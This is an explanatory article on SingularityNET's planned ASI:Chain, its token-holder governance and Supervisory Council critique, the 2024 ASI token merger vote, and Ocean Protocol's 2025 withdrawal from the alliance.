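Goertzel argues that AI agents need better infrastructure than existing blockchains can provide. In the DefiLlama interview *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, he says they need a blockchain that handles computing, memory, coordination and governance, and doesn't "just serve as a settlement ledger". This could explain the marketplace's slow progress. It is also a concession, because Montes and Goertzel had presented SingularityNET's platform as a watershed, and it used Ethereum mainly to list services and settle payments.

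The proposed solution is ASI:Chain, which SingularityNET is building with Fetch.ai and the computing company CUDOS as part of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which grew out of the 2024 token merger. In an ordinary blockchain, each new block of transactions follows a single earlier block, but in ASI:Chain a block can follow several, so the network can process many transactions in parallel. ASI:Chain will also have sections, called shards, that can use different methods for agreeing on the record. A shard for rapid trading might use a different method from a shard for places with unreliable internet, according to the alliance's press release on DL News.

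The project wants developers to write the smart contracts in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. Goertzel says these contracts could search a store of knowledge, explore alternatives and commit to one, whereas ordinary contracts mostly update stored values. Agents could also share partial results and memories instead of just sending each other requests. If this works, the result would be closer to the "society of minds" than a market in which one service buys a finished translation from another is.

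For safety, Goertzel relies on checking what a program will do before it runs, and on rules that delay changes and put decisions to a vote. The checks could be valuable for programs written in MeTTa, but they would not reveal what a large neural network on a private server will do. Much of today's most capable AI consists of such networks.

Goertzel expects the earliest demand to be for computing and memory, with customers paying in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. This would be easier for customers, who wouldn't have to worry about the price of the project's own token. But it would weaken the link between the network's success and the value of that token, which would be used mainly to pay the network's transaction fees.

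The alliance also makes a commercial case. In The Defiant's *asicloud exits beta and starts delivering enterprise grade ai workloads*, Luke Gniwecki of CUDOS says that businesses face capacity shortages at the big cloud companies and have trouble switching between them. ASI:Cloud, which combines CUDOS's computers with SingularityNET's software, is meant to be an alternative. In the press release on ASI:Chain, the alliance says that most major enterprises already use AI agents. That suggests a large potential market, but those businesses evidently adopted agents before ASI:Chain existed.

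The ASI Alliance unveiled a developer version at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025 and promised technology in which "no single company holds the keys". It also released an early version of Hyperon. Developers could open accounts, transfer assets in a test environment and try out applications, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025).

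As of April 2026, the developer version was still the only one running, according to *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026), an article by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure. The alliance planned a public test network for later that year and the full network for late 2026 or early 2027, and hoped to attract 20,000 developers by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the public test network had opened by the start of December.

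## Has SingularityNET been run in the democratic way it promised?

Montes and Goertzel promise "democratized" AI in their article's title. A marketplace can be democratic in the sense that anyone may buy or sell there, but Goertzel also wants a vast number of people to control AGI, and they would need a fair way to make decisions together. SingularityNET has had years to practice this kind of decision-making. Its token holders have voted on major proposals, and an elected council has publicly criticized the leadership. But the Foundation wrote the proposals, decided when and how people could vote on them, and controlled nearly all the money.

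### The promised handover

The 2019 white paper included a schedule for giving token holders more power, with one vote for each token. According to the *Decentralization Blueprint*, holders would vote on minor changes in the first two years, with 51% needed to pass them. In the third and fourth years they would vote on major changes, also with a 51% threshold. In the fifth year, the threshold for major changes would rise to 65%.

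Raising the threshold to 65% made it easier for a minority to block a change, but only the Foundation could start a vote. It put large decisions to token holders under the 65% rule as finished proposals to accept or reject, and it chose the voting method and which wallets qualified. Rachmany and colleagues distinguish "community input" from "community rights."

The white papers had suggested something closer to a cooperative. Built on Cardano quotes a description of the network as a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative" and reports the hope that it would become a true decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions and manages shared money through rules and votes on a blockchain.

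The plan to issue a second billion tokens also set out who would receive them. Half would go to the Foundation and 30% to Deep Funding, its grant program. The other 20% was for smaller funds, including 1.5% for the Supervisory Council. The council passed a third of its share to the Ambassador Program, a group of community members who promote the project. Token holders approved this division, but it is unclear whether their vote was binding. Rachmany and colleagues write in one place that changes to the division need 65% of the vote, but elsewhere they call the vote advisory.

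In practice, the Foundation managed the wallets for all these funds, although the ambassadors could spend a quarterly allowance as they liked. The Foundation could stop many payments at once and cut off almost all the groups within three months. The groups also couldn't vote with the tokens set aside for them. Otherwise, Deep Funding's 30% share of new tokens could have made it a serious counterweight to the Foundation in a close vote.

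SingularityNET isn't unusual in this respect. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Three-Body Problem* (2024) that a few people who hold the passphrase to a shared wallet often have ultimate control of a DAO, and often have no legal duty to follow its members' votes.

### One token, one vote

Suppose an organization has issued 1,000 tokens. One person holds 200, and a hundred others hold eight each. The large holder supports a proposal that all the others oppose. If everyone votes, the proposal gets 20% and fails. But if only 13 of the small holders vote, the result depends on how the organization counts votes.

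| Method of counting | Yes | No | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 200 | 104 | 66% |
| One person, one vote | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| Square root of each person's tokens | 14.1 | 36.8 | 28% |

With one vote per token, a person with a fifth of the tokens can clear a 65% threshold when turnout is low, even if every other voter is opposed. Anyone with enough money can also buy more votes before the next ballot.

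Deep Funding uses a form of quadratic voting, the last method in the table, to choose which projects receive grants. This reduces the advantage of large holders, but a large holder can get around it by splitting 200 tokens among 25 wallets to pose as 25 small holders. The same trick works against one person, one vote, unless somebody checks that every account belongs to a different person. Splitting tokens doesn't help when each token has one vote, since 200 tokens give 200 votes however many wallets they are in. This is a good practical reason for token voting on a blockchain, where people can remain anonymous.

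Another argument for token voting is that people with the most money at stake have the most reason to vote carefully. Companies give shareholders votes on much the same basis. But few people would call a company democratic because its shareholders can vote, and AGI would affect billions of people who own no tokens. The Supervisory Council likewise argued that neither open-source code nor a blockchain can replace including the people AGI will affect.

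Low turnout has been a problem in practice. Fewer than 100 voters elected the council, in a ballot that gave more weight to people with more tokens. Deep Funding's votes drew about 100 wallets, and Rachmany and colleagues suspect that most belonged to teams competing for the grants. They also write that the Foundation held enough voting tokens to control the result of a vote, though they don't say how many.

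The SingularityNET Ambassador Program tried a different system. Its *Principles and Assumptions* argues for keeping tradable tokens out of governance so that large holders can't dominate. Participants can earn one vote each after 12 hours in the program and six hours of completed tasks. This favors people with spare time, but they can't buy extra votes. The ambassadors' votes also give them no power over the Foundation.

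### What the elected council found

The council that helped write the *Decentralization Blueprint* had three members and a seven-month term. The Foundation set the council's budget, ran the election and assigned five employees to a task force with the three elected members. The elected members could appoint up to four more. Two of them, Grace Rachmany and Daniel Ospina, wrote most of the document with Elizabeth Cusma of the task force and Esther Galfalvi, who worked for the Foundation. The four writers held workshops and invited public comments, but had full discretion over which to use. They also admit that the council members began with no idea why people had voted for them.

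The Foundation developed its strategy "in a fully centralized manner", they write, mainly around Goertzel's ideas about AGI and the search for money and partners to support them. Many supporters had joined because they shared his vision, so some may have been happy with this. But it left them few ways to correct a mistake. For instance, when the marketplace strategy did not succeed, the project had no process for rethinking it in public.

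Rachmany and colleagues worry most about ethics and safety. They report that SingularityNET was spending more and more on development and infrastructure but "almost nothing" on ethics and safety. No independent body could stop an unsafe project. A team was drafting a risk management framework, but it had no practical influence yet, and a separate ethics initiative was still looking for money. Rachmany and colleagues also say that nobody was asking what "beneficial" AGI meant or whom it should benefit.

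They give no spending figures, so "almost nothing" is an insider's impression. The council members also had experience setting up governance for other organizations, which may have inclined them to see a need for more of it. But if Galfalvi's job at the Foundation affected the document, it probably made the criticism milder.

The Foundation deserves credit for paying for this work and letting the authors publish it. SingularityNET also publicized the result (Jengar, 2024, *SingularityNET (AGIX) Releases Final Supervisory Council Progress Update*). Rachmany thanks the Foundation in an epilogue and says the council showed that a self-governing body could be competent and diverse. Deep Funding let token holders choose which projects received grants, although the Foundation set the budget and released the payments.

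### The case for going slowly

SingularityNET calls its approach "progressive decentralization", meaning that the community gets more control over decisions as it becomes able to use that control. The Foundation told the council that it wanted to hand over the community's wallets, but also to make sure people spent the money responsibly.

SingularityNET had reasons to be careful about giving its community control of funds. Members of a DAO can decide to divide the money among themselves instead of funding the project. If several people have to sign each payment, one absence can delay everybody's pay. People paid in tokens usually sell them right away, which pushes the price down, so a community that spent its tokens too quickly could damage the whole project.

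The council accepted some of this. Rachmany and colleagues thought an earlier attempt to hand over the treasury would have been premature, and they advised against moving the core software out of the Foundation yet. They also noted some progress in how the Foundation set its budget, which a group of 12 managers had approved since 2023, rather than the chief executive and the finance chief setting it. The Foundation had also written down its payment procedures so that somebody else could eventually take them over.

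Even a gradual handover should transfer some power within a reasonable time. The white paper had called for the community to take over its wallets, but five years later the Foundation still managed them. The council proposed a compromise in which each group would control its own wallet, but software would limit how much it could withdraw each month or quarter. This addressed the main fear about spending, because a group that made bad decisions could waste its allowance but not its whole reserve.

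People who disagree with the Foundation can also leave, because anyone can copy open-source software such as Hyperon and develop it without the Foundation's permission. In an interview with DL News, Goertzel presents AGI built on the alliance's network as a global commons, like the internet or Linux. The freedom to copy the code limits the Foundation's power over it in a way that voting can't, but people who leave can't take the treasury with them, and AGI research is expensive.

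### The merger vote

The Foundation negotiated the 2024 token merger in private with Fetch.ai, which runs a blockchain for AI agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a data exchange. The three projects announced the deal in March and planned to replace their tokens with a new one called ASI. In the announcement, which wallstreet-online published as *Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, Goertzel said that AGI should arrive in an "open, democratic and decentralized way".

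The terms of the alliance were already settled. According to ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, Goertzel would lead it with Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy of Ocean. Each AGIX token would become 0.43335 ASI, which wasn't necessarily a loss because each ASI token was supposed to be worth more.

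The merger would, however, dilute AGIX holders' votes. The planned supply of two billion AGIX would become about 867 million ASI, roughly a third of the planned 2.63 billion ASI. In alliance-wide votes, holders from the other two projects could therefore outvote all the AGIX holders combined.

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* told AGIX holders to expect a ballot in the week of 1 April, with one vote per token. The Supervisory Council, worried about the centralization of power, publicly opposed the Foundation's position. The two bodies issued a joint statement on the alliance. Rachmany and colleagues noticed that the Foundation's employees did not contradict its policy in public, and wondered whether their own dissent would count against them if they wanted to work with SingularityNET again.

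SingularityNET's token holders approved the merger, and Fetch.ai announced the result on 16 April in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024). Mayer Brown reports that the proposal needed a supermajority at SingularityNET, while Ocean joined without a token-holder vote. In the one of Fetch.ai's three votes that concerned merging with AGIX, 99.55% of votes were in favor and turnout was 43.79%, just above the required 40%, according to Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024). Comparable figures for SingularityNET's vote are hard to find, so it is unclear how many holders took part or whether the Foundation's own tokens decided the outcome.

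The alliance was also writing a constitution in private, and planned to release it only after publishing the result of the vote. Some of the rules were available sooner in the alliance's vision paper, and Mayer Brown described them two days after the announcement. Admitting a new member, creating more tokens or changing the constitution of the governing council would require two-thirds of that council and a majority of the token votes. The three foundations would also have to ratify a decision before it created binding obligations. The council and the foundations would make many other decisions, and council members would have no legal duty to act in token holders' interests.

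Secrecy during the negotiations is easy to defend, since a leak could have moved the prices of all three tokens. Rachmany and colleagues accept that the Foundation could hardly have consulted everyone at that stage. Shareholders also usually vote on mergers that executives have already negotiated, but they normally receive the full terms first. The Foundation could have waited for the constitution before holding the vote. The council had asked for a period of public discussion before major votes, which would have delayed the merger but not required open negotiations.

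### What became of the alliance

The alliance postponed the new token. In *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Update on ASI Token Merger* (2024), it announced that from 1 July AGIX and OCEAN would merge into Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, as a temporary step, with the name ASI to come later. The name change was still pending in 2026, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*. AGIX holders who converted their tokens therefore received FET, and others were still converting theirs as scheduled releases unlocked them.

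Ocean left the alliance on 9 October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean's foundation withdrew its directors and resigned with immediate effect, saying it wanted to manage its token independently. Forkast reports that Ocean blamed pressure from Fetch.ai over token conversion and accused both partners of breaking a core commitment of the alliance.

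Ocean's former partners also had complaints. According to Unchained's *Ocean Protocol Accused of Dumping $120 Million in Fetch.ai Tokens*, the blockchain analysts Bubblemaps traced 661 million OCEAN that Ocean had apparently converted into about 286 million FET. Nearly 270 million FET then went to the Binance exchange or to a firm that arranges private trades. Sheikh called the transfers unauthorized. Sending tokens to an exchange suggests a plan to sell them, but the transfers alone don't show whether Ocean had the right to sell.

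The alliance's board responded by suspending the bridge that holders used to convert their tokens. In the *Statement from the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the directors said that Ocean appeared to have broken its contract and that its actions had hurt the token's price. They were also asking lawyers whether the community could decide what to do with the 110 million FET still reserved for conversions, including whether to destroy them.

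That would have given token holders a say in part of the aftermath. The organizations' leaders had made the largest decisions. Ocean's foundation joined without a vote and resigned by sending a notice, and the board then closed the bridge on its own authority. Datawallet reports that holders had never converted about 270 million OCEAN in some 37,000 wallets. Ocean's token now trades separately again. SingularityNET stayed in the alliance with Fetch.ai and CUDOS, and most votes of its former AGIX holders who converted now depend on how much FET they own.
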